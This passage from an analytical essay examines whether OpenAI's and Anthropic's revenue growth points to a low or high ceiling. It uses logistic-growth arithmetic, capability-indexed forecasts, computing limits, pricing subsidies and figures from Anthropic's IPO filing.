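Here R(t) is revenue at time t, K is the ceiling that revenue approaches, r is the underlying growth rate and t₀ is the date when revenue reaches half the ceiling. With r = ln 5, or about 1.61, revenue grows fivefold a year when it is far below the ceiling.

To find the growth rate at any moment, write u for e^(−r(t − t₀)), so that R = K / (1 + u). Differentiating gives dR/dt = rKu / (1 + u)². Dividing by R leaves ru / (1 + u), and since R/K is 1 / (1 + u), the fraction u / (1 + u) equals 1 − R/K. The growth rate is therefore

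r(1 − R/K)

In logistic growth, revenue at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of the underlying rate, which is practically indistinguishable from exponential growth. It still grows at 90% of that rate when it reaches 10% of the ceiling, and at 50% when it reaches half. Several years of steady several-fold growth therefore show that the ceiling is still far above current revenue, but not how far.

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start from a combined run rate of $130 billion, with an underlying rate of 5x a year, close to their actual growth in 2025. After n years, revenue is K / (1 + (K/130 − 1) / 5ⁿ), with K in billions. The results in billions of dollars are:

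| Ceiling | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 430 | 790 | 950 |
| $10 trillion | 620 | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| None | 650 | 3,250 | 16,250 |

After one year, the two ceilings give figures that differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is too little to tell them apart because nobody knows the underlying growth rate. A $10 trillion ceiling with a rate of 3.5x gives $440 billion after one year, almost the same as a $1 trillion ceiling with a rate of 5x. After two years, the first case gives about $1.4 trillion and the second about $790 billion, a gap too large for any plausible accounting error to explain.

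Growth has recently been nearer 2.4x than 5x a year, so the two curves would take longer to separate than in the example. Suppose each curve is growing at 2.4x a year now. The underlying rate is then about 2.7x with a $1 trillion ceiling and slightly above 2.4x with a $10 trillion one. After one year, revenue is $290 billion with the lower ceiling and $310 billion with the higher one. After two years, near the end of 2028, the figures are $530 billion and $720 billion, and the higher figure reaches twice the lower one only after three years. At the current pace, revenue through 2028 may not show which ceiling is right.

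### Which ceilings an ordinary technology could reach

The likely ceiling depends on which markets AI companies would take revenue from. Industry forecasts for 2025 put annual world spending at about $700 billion for public cloud services, $1 trillion for advertising, $1.2 trillion for software, and a little over $5 trillion for all information technology, which includes phones, networks and consulting. Cloud and software spending overlap, and both are part of the $5 trillion.

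If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their share of just over half of the generative AI market, a combined revenue ceiling of $1 trillion implies nearly $2 trillion for the industry. That is more than the world now spends on software and about a third of what it spends on information technology. AI could reach that revenue as an ordinary technology, since it can replace some software, answer questions that people now take to search engines, and do work that companies now buy from consultants.

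The speed would still be unusual. Amazon began selling cloud services in 2006, and the cloud industry took nearly twenty years to reach $700 billion. In the example with a 5x underlying rate and the lower ceiling, OpenAI and Anthropic pass that figure in two years.

A ceiling of $10 trillion for the two companies implies about $19 trillion for the industry, more than three times what the world spends on information technology. The remainder beyond that spending would have to come from money that employers now pay to workers, and $19 trillion is roughly a third of the world's wages. It is also close to the $20 trillion at which Erdil thought AI would have automated all remote work. No technology that companies buy as a tool for their staff has earned revenue close to this.

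In terms of the formula, the slow view is consistent with a high ceiling and a low growth rate, as in Erdil's forecast, or with a low ceiling and a high growth rate. The fast view requires both to be high, so neither a large revenue figure nor a fast growth rate is enough by itself to favor it.

Ceilings of $2–5 trillion for the two companies are harder to classify. Information technology as a whole reached about $5 trillion after some seventy years of commercial computing, so an ordinary technology can become that large, but none has done so within a few years.

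### Why a slowdown can mislead

Taken literally, the formula counts against the fast-transformation view. If the underlying rate is 5x and growth has dropped to 2.4x, revenue must already be about 46% of its ceiling, which puts the ceiling near $285 billion.

The same calculation would have failed badly at the start of 2024, when the surge that followed ChatGPT's launch was fading. Epoch AI later fitted two models to OpenAI's revenue, one with a constant growth rate and one whose rate could change once. A test that penalizes extra complexity favored the second model, which placed the change at the end of 2023. It estimated that revenue grew 13.8x a year before the change (90% interval 9.5–20x) and 3.2x a year afterward (3.0–3.4x).

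OpenAI's run rate was about $2 billion at that point. If its growth had followed a single S-curve, the drop from 13.8x to 3.2x would have meant that revenue was at 56% of its ceiling, which would have been about $3.6 billion a year. OpenAI passed that level around the middle of 2024 and now earns about fourteen times as much.

Growth on a single S-curve keeps falling toward zero, but OpenAI's stayed near 3.2x for the next nineteen months. A drop to a lower but steady rate is therefore weak evidence that revenue is nearing a ceiling. The three months since August are too short to show whether 2.4x is a new steady rate or whether growth is still slowing.

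Anthropic's revenue also wrongly appeared to be nearing a ceiling in 2026. Revenue that follows an S-curve grows by the most dollars per quarter when it is halfway to its ceiling. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose most between the first and second quarters, which would put its ceiling at roughly $65–80 billion a year, depending on when the increase peaked. By the end of October, its run rate was above that range.

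Such errors happen because AI companies sell several products, and each new kind of product can start its own S-curve. Total revenue is the sum of these curves. Growth slows as older products approach their ceilings and speeds up when a newer one becomes large enough to affect the total.

Suppose that today's products earn $128 billion and have a ceiling of $280 billion, while a new product earns $2 billion and has a ceiling of $1 trillion. Both have an underlying rate of 5x, which makes the total grow at about 2.4x now, as it really has. The total then develops as follows, in billions of dollars:

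| Years from now | Today's products | New product | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 2 | 130 | – |
| 1 | 226 | 10 | 236 | 1.8x |
| 2 | 267 | 48 | 315 | 1.3x |
| 3 | 277 | 200 | 478 | 1.5x |
| 4 | 280 | 556 | 836 | 1.7x |

Someone who looked only at total revenue after two years would see 1.3x growth and conclude that the market was nearly full. The new product would make up 15% of revenue, and company accounts might not report it separately.

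Ordinary adoption of several products in succession can also look like transformation. You and Bye suggest that the surge in early 2026 may have been temporary, and that it came from coding agents becoming good enough around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A series of such products, each with a modest ceiling, could produce several-fold annual growth for years even if none of them did most of people's work.

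But each year's new products would have to bring in much more revenue than the previous year's. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year from $130 billion while sales of existing products held steady, new products would have to add $260 billion in the first year, $780 billion in the second and $2.3 trillion in the third. The $780 billion is slightly more than the world spends on public cloud services, and the $2.3 trillion is about what it spends on software and advertising together. A third year of tripling would therefore probably require AI companies to be paid for work that people are now paid to do.

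## Whether better models or wider use drive the growth

AI companies could keep adding products on that scale if each improvement in the models creates new demand. Doing so would be much harder if recent growth came mostly from people catching up with what the models could already do. You and Bye call the first cause progress and the second diffusion. Growth from progress can last as long as the models keep improving. They admit this is a trivial point, but they see decent reasons to expect at least a few more years of improvement. Growth from diffusion slows a lot after a few years, as a product runs out of new users.

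Growth from better models fits the fast-transformation view, whose supporters expect the models to keep improving. But rapid growth from wider use fits poorly with the slow-diffusion view, because it would mean that firms adopted existing models within months. It would support that view only later, when the growth ran out.

### How a new capability starts a new curve

According to You and Bye, two revenue surges began when models became good enough for a new use. In the first, ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold. Before that, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. They link the second surge, in early 2026, to coding agents and Opus 4.5.

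If each threshold starts a new S-curve, total growth depends on how many thresholds are left. You and Bye suggest that the next ones might be agents that can carry out large projects, or agents that automate white-collar work outside coding. Alternatively, demand for frontier AI as a whole could saturate, and later improvements would add little revenue.

The thresholds are hard to see in benchmark scores. Opus 4.5, the model that You and Bye associate with the surge, scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored 153. The product around Opus 4.5 probably explains part of the surge, since programmers could use the model through Claude Code. ChatGPT also owed much of its success to a chat window that anyone could use. Product design contributed to growth in both cases, along with better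 models, so a forecaster who watches only benchmark scores could miss the next surge.

### Revenue by product

If coding agents started a new growth curve, coding should account for much of the recent revenue, but the companies publish little data that would show whether it does. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, found few concrete product figures in Anthropic's prospectus. The prospectus divides the business into the Claude Platform, on which other companies build their own products; Claude Code, a coding agent; and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files and operate other software.

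The most recent dated figure for Claude Code is a run rate above $2.5 billion in early February 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If Anthropic's total run rate grew steadily during the first quarter, it was about $14 billion in early February, and Claude Code made up about 18% of it. Coding's share of revenue was higher, because companies that sell coding tools built on Claude pay through the Platform.

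An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth and said Claude Code and enterprise customers together bring in more than half of its revenue. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* put the enterprise share alone above 80% in June. Enterprises also buy Claude Code, so the categories overlap and neither figure gives the share from coding. Even less is public about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The figures reported for OpenAI this autumn cover consumers, businesses and advertising, and they include Codex revenue in the first two without listing it separately.

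Revenue from office work outside software still looks small. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Anthropic's Enterprise subscription for something other than coding. Even at $900 a year each, Anthropic would need about 90 million such users to earn its $81 billion run rate from them.

Cowork may be the start of a new curve. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026 and told investors that adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. Claude Code's run rate passed $2.5 billion about a year after its preview. If Cowork does the same, it will reach that level in early 2027, about 3% of Anthropic's October run rate. It could earn less, because "adoption" may refer to users, and office users spend little so far. A new curve outside software could therefore be growing quickly without yet adding much to Anthropic's total revenue,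 as in the two-product example above.

Another clue is how much existing customers have increased their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times what it had been a year before. If both numbers cover the same period, those earlier customers account for about three quarters of current revenue and new customers for the rest.

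That rules out diffusion in which most of the growth comes from signing up new companies, but not diffusion inside companies. A bank that let 20 programmers try Claude Code last year and gives it to 2,000 this year counts as an existing customer, and it might have expanded its use without any improvement in the model. The Morningstar analyst saw a third cause in customers using more tokens (the small pieces of text that developers charge for) per task, because agents now take more steps.

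### The revenue-anchored model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, turned the link between progress and revenue into a forecast. They wanted to predict when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Larsen had extended revenue over time, but their model extends it over capability:

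1. Measure the capability of the best models on the ECI. In the model, ECI rises by a constant amount each time "effective compute" grows tenfold. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better software.
2. Fit an exponential curve to the leading AI company's run rate at each level of capability. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points.
3. Guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder.
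4. Work out the ECI score at which the curve reaches that revenue, and forecast when models will reach the score.

If the run rate is R₀ when the best score is E₀, the curve gives the run rate at any later score E as

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

In August, the AI Futures Project put the ECI at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Taken literally, that means revenue grows 10x a year. The advantage of extrapolating revenue from capability rather than time is that the forecast can slow if companies build fewer data centers or speed up if AI accelerates research.

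The team expected Anthropic's growth to slow soon and used 5–7x a year, rather than 10x, as its median for the current rate. At that rate, with capability rising 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold for every 18–21 points gained.

The next table starts from Anthropic's $65 billion run rate at the end of July 2026 and shows how the date changes with the assumptions. The revenue levels are examples, not the team's own guesses.

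| Revenue when the Automated Coder arrives | 10x a year | 6x a year | 2.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | June 2027 | September 2027 | late 2028 |
| $1 trillion | October 2027 | early 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| $2 trillion | January 2028 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

When growth is fast, a wrong guess about the revenue level matters fairly little. At 6x a year, doubling the level moves the date by less than five months. The growth rate matters more. Slowing to 2.4x, the recent combined pace of OpenAI and Anthropic, adds more than a year to every date.

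The AI Futures Project lists several weaknesses of the method. Revenue also depends on the share of computing a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margin on that service. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI.

For these reasons it gave more weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The uplift from an Automated Coder is clearer than the revenue a company would be earning when it had one. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x, assumed that the part above 1x doubles every five months, and expected the Automated Coder at 20x. Reaching 20x takes a little over four doublings, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

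The uplift method has its own problem, because estimates of current uplift vary widely. METR measured 1.04–1.2x in a study that it thought was biased downward, while the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey was 4x. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the forecast date for an Automated Coder ranges from autumn 2027 with a starting uplift of 4x to spring 2030 with 1.04x.

Methods based on uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do all gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs before working out the results. But the team said it might have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed its existing views, so the agreement is weak evidence. After weighing the methods and making their own adjustments, the three forecasters still reached different medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

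### How well revenue has followed capability

Epoch AI's scores can be used to check the rule of 10x per 15 points. The table compares the rise in run rates from the start of 2024 to August 2026 with the rise in the best available score. For an individual company, that means the best score among its own models.

| | Run rate, start of 2024 ($ billions) | Run rate, August 2026 ($ billions) | Rise in best ECI score | ECI points per tenfold rise in revenue |
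|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.09 | 65 | 41 | 14.5 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 40 | 36 | 27 |
| Combined | 2.1 | 105 | 36 | 21 |

The rule fits Anthropic almost perfectly. OpenAI's models improved nearly as much, but a tenfold increase in its revenue came with almost twice as many points of improvement. Anthropic started with almost no revenue and took some of its later revenue from OpenAI, so its ratio probably overstates how much better models increase revenue across the whole market. The combined ratio implies 5x revenue growth for every 15 points, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range. The 2023 scores are uncertain by several points, which could change all three ratios somewhat.

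The rule has predicted revenue poorly since August. On November 11, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. Under the rule, the rise from 161 to 174 should have multiplied Anthropic's revenue by 10^(13/15), or about 7.4, taking it from $65 billion to about $480 billion. Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, 1.25 times the earlier figure. Even if revenue grew only 5–7x per 15 points, the expected increase would be 4–5.4x.

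This comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody could have paid for Fable 5.2 in October, before Anthropic released it on November 9. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With that score, the rule implies 3.4x and the 5–7x range implies 2.4–2.8x, which are both still far too high.

The scores may not be fully comparable. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates every other score. Its 90% intervals for the best models of last summer extend about three points either way, and scores far above the fixed points depend on fewer benchmarks, because fewer are still hard for those models. The starting point is also debatable, since Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. Even if capability had risen by only four points between August and October, though, the rule would still imply 1.8x growth, so measurement error can't explain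 the whole gap.

A lag is more plausible. Companies need time to test a new model, and a constant lag would not show up while capability and revenue both rise steadily. It would show up after a sudden jump in capability, such as the one this autumn. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 has this pattern. Using the run rates that Willison (2026) collected from Anthropic's announcements, with the later $65 billion figure:

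- From the end of 2025 to April 6, Anthropic's best public score rose 5 points. The rule implies 2.2x growth, and revenue grew 3.3x.
- From April 6 to the end of July, it rose 7.5 points. The rule implies 3.2x growth, and revenue grew 2.2x.

The rule implies 6.8x growth over the whole period, and revenue grew 7.2x. Revenue grew fastest in the months after Opus 4.5, when the scores were rising more slowly, as one would expect if customers were still adopting a model that was already available. If the rule still holds with a lag of a few months, Anthropic's run rate should reach roughly $380–480 billion by spring 2027. A figure near $150 billion would mean the rule no longer holds.

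Other evidence already suggests that revenue and capability are diverging. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model until November 9, yet its run rate was flat in October and November. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues concluded that each ECI point has recently been adding more to the speed of AI research than earlier points did. None of the methods they listed extrapolates revenue directly. Since August, each point has been adding less to revenue. The newest gains in capability may be most useful to AI companies themselves, which would fit the fast-transformation view without producing much revenue at first.

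### The computing limit

The model leaves out a constraint on how fast any AI company can grow. A company earns revenue by using computing to answer its customers' requests, so

revenue = total computing × share used for customers × revenue per unit of that computing

The growth multiple for revenue is the product of the growth multiples for a company's total computing, the share it uses for customers, and the revenue it earns per unit of computing used for customers. Suppose a company's computing triples in a year and the share it uses for customers rises from 40% to 50%. If each unit earns as much as before, revenue grows 3 × 1.25 = 3.75x. To grow 10x, the company would also have to earn about 2.7 times as much per unit.

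Anthropic has probably managed something like this once, because the apparent tripling of its revenue per chip in 2026 had to come from the last two quantities. Repeating that would be harder because the share used for customers can't exceed 100%. A company that came close would have little computing left for training better models, so more diffusion would mean slower progress.

Revenue per unit of computing has no fixed ceiling. A company can raise prices, find customers who value the service more, or improve its software so that the same chips do more work. Lower prices don't necessarily reduce revenue per unit. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Opus 5.5 cut what customers pay per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Revenue per unit would rise by about 20% if the new model needs half as much computing for the same task, but fall by about 40% if it needs as much as before.

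The limit makes the rapid catch-up described above unlikely. To reach $380 billion by spring, Anthropic's run rate would have to grow almost sixfold from July. Computing that triples in a year grows about 1.9x in seven months, so the remaining factor of three would have to come from the other two quantities.

There are signs that a shortage of computing held Anthropic back in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion, about 30% of the quarter's revenue, on computing under short-term commitments, which Rijo notes cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A company would be unlikely to pay that premium unless customers wanted more than it had planned to supply. But Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue in the same quarter, and a company short of computing has little reason to cut prices unless its rivals are doing so.

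The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), instead blamed the slowdown on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and Fable had problems with data retention. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The $10 billion increase in October is consistent with that forecast, and came soon after Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5.5 in September. But weaker models can't fully explain the slowdown, because OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, about the same as Anthropic's 47%. If customers had simply moved to the better model, OpenAI should have grown faster.

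A shortage of computing doesn't explain OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn very well either, since the reported reasons were a disappointing model and customers who spent less than expected. The two companies' combined run rate has recently grown 2.4x a year, which is slower than computing if that is still tripling every year. Demand or price now seems to matter at least as much as supply for their combined growth.

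Over several years, the limit on revenue depends on how much computing the companies order. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has about $901 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $452 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of a little under $110 billion a year. In Amodei's example, $100 billion of computing supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, Anthropic's average spending would support about $160 billion of revenue a year. Reaching Goldman Sachs's estimate of $442 billion for 2029 would take almost $300 billion of computing that year, so Anthropic would have to order much more computing or earn much more from each dollar it spends on it.

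As You and Bye point out, revenue also pays for computing, which helps produce better models, which bring in more revenue. The limit therefore rises as a company grows. But companies have to order computing a year or two ahead, so a surge in demand can reach the limit long before the new revenue pays for more capacity.

### Observations that would separate the two causes

The most direct test is to track spending while no better model comes out. If revenue keeps growing at about the same rate for six months after a release, wider use must be driving most of the growth. If growth fades within weeks and returns with the next model, better models matter more. So far the gaps between releases have been too short for this test. Epoch AI's list shows Anthropic releasing new Opus models in February, April, May and July 2026, and large companies can take longer than those gaps to adopt one. The test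 also needs monthly revenue for each AI company, which they seldom publish, and it only works if the companies have spare computing capacity, since a company that can't serve more customers will stop growing regardless of demand.

Open-weight models offer a way around the short gaps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July, about the same as OpenAI's best models in early March. A customer who needs only what AI could do in March can therefore use Kimi instead, probably for less. If spending on the newest closed models keeps growing while these alternatives are available, customers must value the latest improvements. If many customers switch to open models, they care more about having a good enough model than having the best one.

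Prices could show whether supply or demand limits revenue growth. A company short of computing capacity should be able to raise the price of an existing model without losing many customers. If the price of the same model falls while the company has spare capacity, demand is the limit, and more data centers won't help much until the models improve or more customers learn to use them.

Spending outside software may be the most informative figure. Anthropic's non-coding business users spend an average of less than $75 a month. That average could rise gradually as employees find more uses for the same tools, or jump within a few months of a release, as spending on coding did after Opus 4.5. A jump to several hundred dollars per user would suggest that models had passed a threshold in office work, as they had in coding. If the average stays below $100 through 2027 even as ECI scores keep climbing,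 better models will have done little for customers outside software.

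## How prices below cost affect the signal

Low prices may also have produced some of the growth. If an AI company charges $70 for a service that costs $100 to provide, customers will probably buy more of it than they would at $100, and some of that revenue could disappear when the price rises. Sceptics attribute much of the industry's growth to such pricing. Whether they are right depends on which costs the prices don't cover and how customers would respond to higher prices.

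### Who pays for cheap AI

People use "subsidy" for several arrangements that affect an AI company's revenue differently.

| Subsidy | Who pays | Effect on the AI company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Usage sold below the cost of serving it | The company's investors | Raises it only if customers are sensitive to price |
| Flat-rate subscriptions that heavy users exceed | Light users, then investors | Could go either way |
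| Free tiers | Investors and paying customers | None at first, some later from upgrades and advertising |
| Training costs that revenue does not cover | Investors | Raises it indirectly, through better models |
| Resellers charging less than they pay | The resellers' venture investors | Raises it directly |
| Suppliers investing in the AI company | The suppliers' shareholders | None, unless the supplier also buys AI |

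Flat-rate subscriptions can make revenue higher or lower than it would be if customers paid for usage at cost. Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month and uses computing that costs the AI company $500. With usage charged at cost, revenue would fall if the programmer cut back to $150 worth of computing, but rise if they cut back only to $300. The company can also reduce this subsidy without changing its listed price, by tightening usage limits. The effect is small at Anthropic, because usage charges bring in about four-fifths of its revenue and subscriptions are only part of the rest.

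Free tiers mostly add costs. OpenAI earns something from free users through advertising, but that business is only about 6% of its run rate.

Revenue is hardest to interpret when it comes from resellers that sell below cost. If a startup pays Anthropic $100 for model access and charges its own customers $70, Anthropic books $100 of profitable revenue, although those customers have agreed to pay only $70. Anthropic's accounts would look healthy until the startup ran out of money, raised its prices or moved to a cheaper model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how much of its revenue comes from such resellers.

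Training costs are harder to classify. A company could treat training as an investment that pays off over many years, and it would then be normal for this year's revenue not to cover it. But Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If revenue depends that heavily on new models, training is closer to a running cost, and prices that don't cover it are too low to last.

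### Anthropic's margins

Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) listed gross margin among the main gaps in what investors knew about Anthropic. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which is mainly computing. The prospectus allows a stricter test of whether revenue covers costs, because the compute and infrastructure costs it reports include training.

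Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculated that Anthropic took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the figure at just under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The table compares this year's quarters, in billions of dollars except for the last two columns.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin | Revenue per dollar of computing |
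|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.73 | −1.67* | about −12%* | about $1.40* |
| Second | 11.56 | 0.97 | 19% | $2.08 |
| Third | 16.96 | −0.57 | 15% | below about $1.80† |

\* This is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure. The half-year computing bill of $8.945 billion comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).
† This is an estimate, explained below.

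The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charges for Anthropic's program of matching its employees' donations. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million primarily to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash donation charges. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't show that Anthropic sells below cost.

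Anthropic said its third-quarter computing costs were up 382% on a year earlier, while revenue was up 1,127%, as reported in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026). Revenue per dollar of computing was therefore about 2.5 times as high as a year earlier. If the year-earlier figure was no higher than the following quarter's, which was about 70 cents, the latest figure is below about $1.80, and Anthropic spent at least $9.4 billion on computing in three months.

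Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and operating expenses, excluding the donation charges, rose by about $4.9 billion. Each additional dollar of revenue therefore came with about 90 cents of additional cost, which is worse than the average. Some of the added cost was presumably for research, so serving the new customers cost less than that. But a company that meets extra demand with computing rented at short notice could be selling its last few billion dollars of usage near or below cost while still making money overall. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace this short-term capacity with cheaper computing from its own dedicated infrastructure.

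The highest margin anyone has taken from the filing is the 85% in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That margin can't account for all computing costs, since computing took 48% of revenue even in the second quarter. If it is the gross margin on serving customers, Anthropic spends about $15 to serve $100 of usage, and its prices are far above cost, excluding training.

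Anthropic also beat its own forecast. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), it had told investors to expect a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million, but it made $974 million.

### OpenAI's cash burn

OpenAI's growth seems to depend more on spending beyond its revenue. If it burns $45 billion of cash in 2026, as it expects, on revenue of about $35 billion, it will spend roughly $2.30 for every dollar it takes in.

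OpenAI's cash use doesn't prove that it sells usage below the cost of serving it. The cash also pays for training, new computing capacity and free ChatGPT users, and the leaked figures don't separate these. Anthropic's computing bill alone exceeded its revenue in late 2025, but two quarters later it made an operating profit after its revenue grew without a rise in prices. OpenAI could do the same, but it expects to use nearly as much cash in 2027.

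### What happens when the price rises to cost

The effect of a subsidy on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in usage when the price rises by 1%. An elasticity of −1.5 means that a 1% price rise cuts usage by about 1.5%. If the elasticity ε stays constant, a price change from P₀ to P₁ changes revenue by the factor

R₁ / R₀ = (P₁ / P₀)^(1 + ε)

The 1 in the exponent is there because each unit sold brings in more money, and ε because customers buy fewer units.

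If an AI company sells usage at 30% below cost and then raises the price to cost, the price rises by a factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. The last column of the table converts the change in revenue into time, using the recent combined growth rate of 2.4x a year.

| Elasticity | Usage | Revenue | Equivalent in months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −16% | +20% | 2.4 gained |
| −1 | −30% | No change | 0 |
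| −1.5 | −41% | −16% | 2.4 lost |
| −2 | −51% | −30% | 5 lost |
| −3 | −66% | −51% | 10 lost |

A subsidy inflates revenue only when the price elasticity of demand is below −1, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by more than 1%. If customers would buy nearly as much at the higher price, the subsidy lowers revenue, and ending it would make revenue jump without anyone using more AI.

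The price elasticity of demand is hard to estimate from the companies' accounts. Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter and customers used more, but they also had better models, and many were still adopting Claude. A good estimate would compare customers whose price changed while the model stayed the same with similar customers whose contracts kept the old price. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already pulled back from Claude Code because of usage costs, so demand responds to price, but this doesn't show by how much.

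The effect of a price increase also depends on which companies make it. If only Anthropic raised prices, many customers could move to OpenAI, and Anthropic's revenue might fall a lot. The combined run rate would fall much less, because most of that money would go to OpenAI. The combined figure depends on how customers respond when both companies charge more, which leaves open-weight models, other developers or using less AI as their main alternatives. The elasticity of combined revenue should therefore be closer to zero than either company's own.

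### Whether the growth was bought

The sceptics' argument is stronger about the level of revenue than about its growth. If OpenAI and Anthropic sold everything at 30% below cost and the price elasticity of demand were −1.5, charging full cost would lower their combined run rate from about $131 billion to $110 billion. That is still almost 17 times the run rate at the start of 2025, compared with 20 times on the reported figures.

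That comparison is still too generous to the sceptics, because it assumes that there was no subsidy at the start of 2025. A constant subsidy raises revenue by the same proportion at the beginning and end of a period, so it does not change the growth multiple. A subsidy can explain fast growth only if it keeps getting deeper. Anthropic's subsidy seems to have become much shallower, since its revenue per dollar of computing rose about fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. A falling share of computing spent on training could explain part of that rise, and the third quarter reversed some of it, but neither fits a company that keeps deepening its subsidy to grow.

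Cash flow supports the same conclusion. Tully found that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital. Customers rather than investors paid for the half-year in which Anthropic grew fastest. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Tully put its cash and short-term investments lower, at $122 billion, which would mean that Anthropic has used as much as $19 billion. That is large relative to the roughly $21 billion it booked in revenue from the start of 2025 through June 2026, but it used the money before 2026, when its revenue was a small fraction of today's.

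Cash flow can make a company's finances look better than they are, because it excludes pay in shares and includes money that customers pay in advance. It also doesn't show subsidies further down the chain. If venture-backed startups resell Claude at a loss, their spending improves Anthropic's cash flow. It is therefore more plausible that Anthropic's customers grew by selling below cost than that Anthropic did, and it remains quite plausible that OpenAI did.

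### Suppliers who invest, and computing already ordered

Some critics worry about circular funding, in which a cloud provider buys shares in an AI company and the company spends the money on the provider's computing. InterCapital reports that Amazon committed another $25 billion of equity to Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, so Amazon's new investment could cover up to a quarter of the bill. Other suppliers may have similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners."

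This circular financing inflates Amazon's sales rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic records Amazon's investment as capital and its own computing bill as a cost. Its revenue rises only if Amazon also buys Claude for its own use, or if the extra capital lets Anthropic charge less and demand is sensitive to price. The distortion is greater in forecasts that measure AI spending by chipmakers' sales, as Erdil's does, because investors' money can become Nvidia's revenue through an AI company before any customer has paid for anything. Supplier investment doesn't account for all of Anthropic's computing. Augment also reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to xAI, a rival with little reason to subsidize it.

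A bigger concern is the money Anthropic has promised to spend, nearly all of it on computing. The total in the amended filing is $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September 2026, according to 정.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments. Tully examined the seven large contracts in the first version of the filing, which total $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Rijo noted that the commitment to Google's cloud alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week.

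Anthropic has $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice the $69.8 billion it would need to pay next year's share. At $1.80 of revenue per dollar of computing, that spending would correspond to about $125 billion of revenue over the 12 months, which requires growth of less than 2x from the run rate at the end of September.

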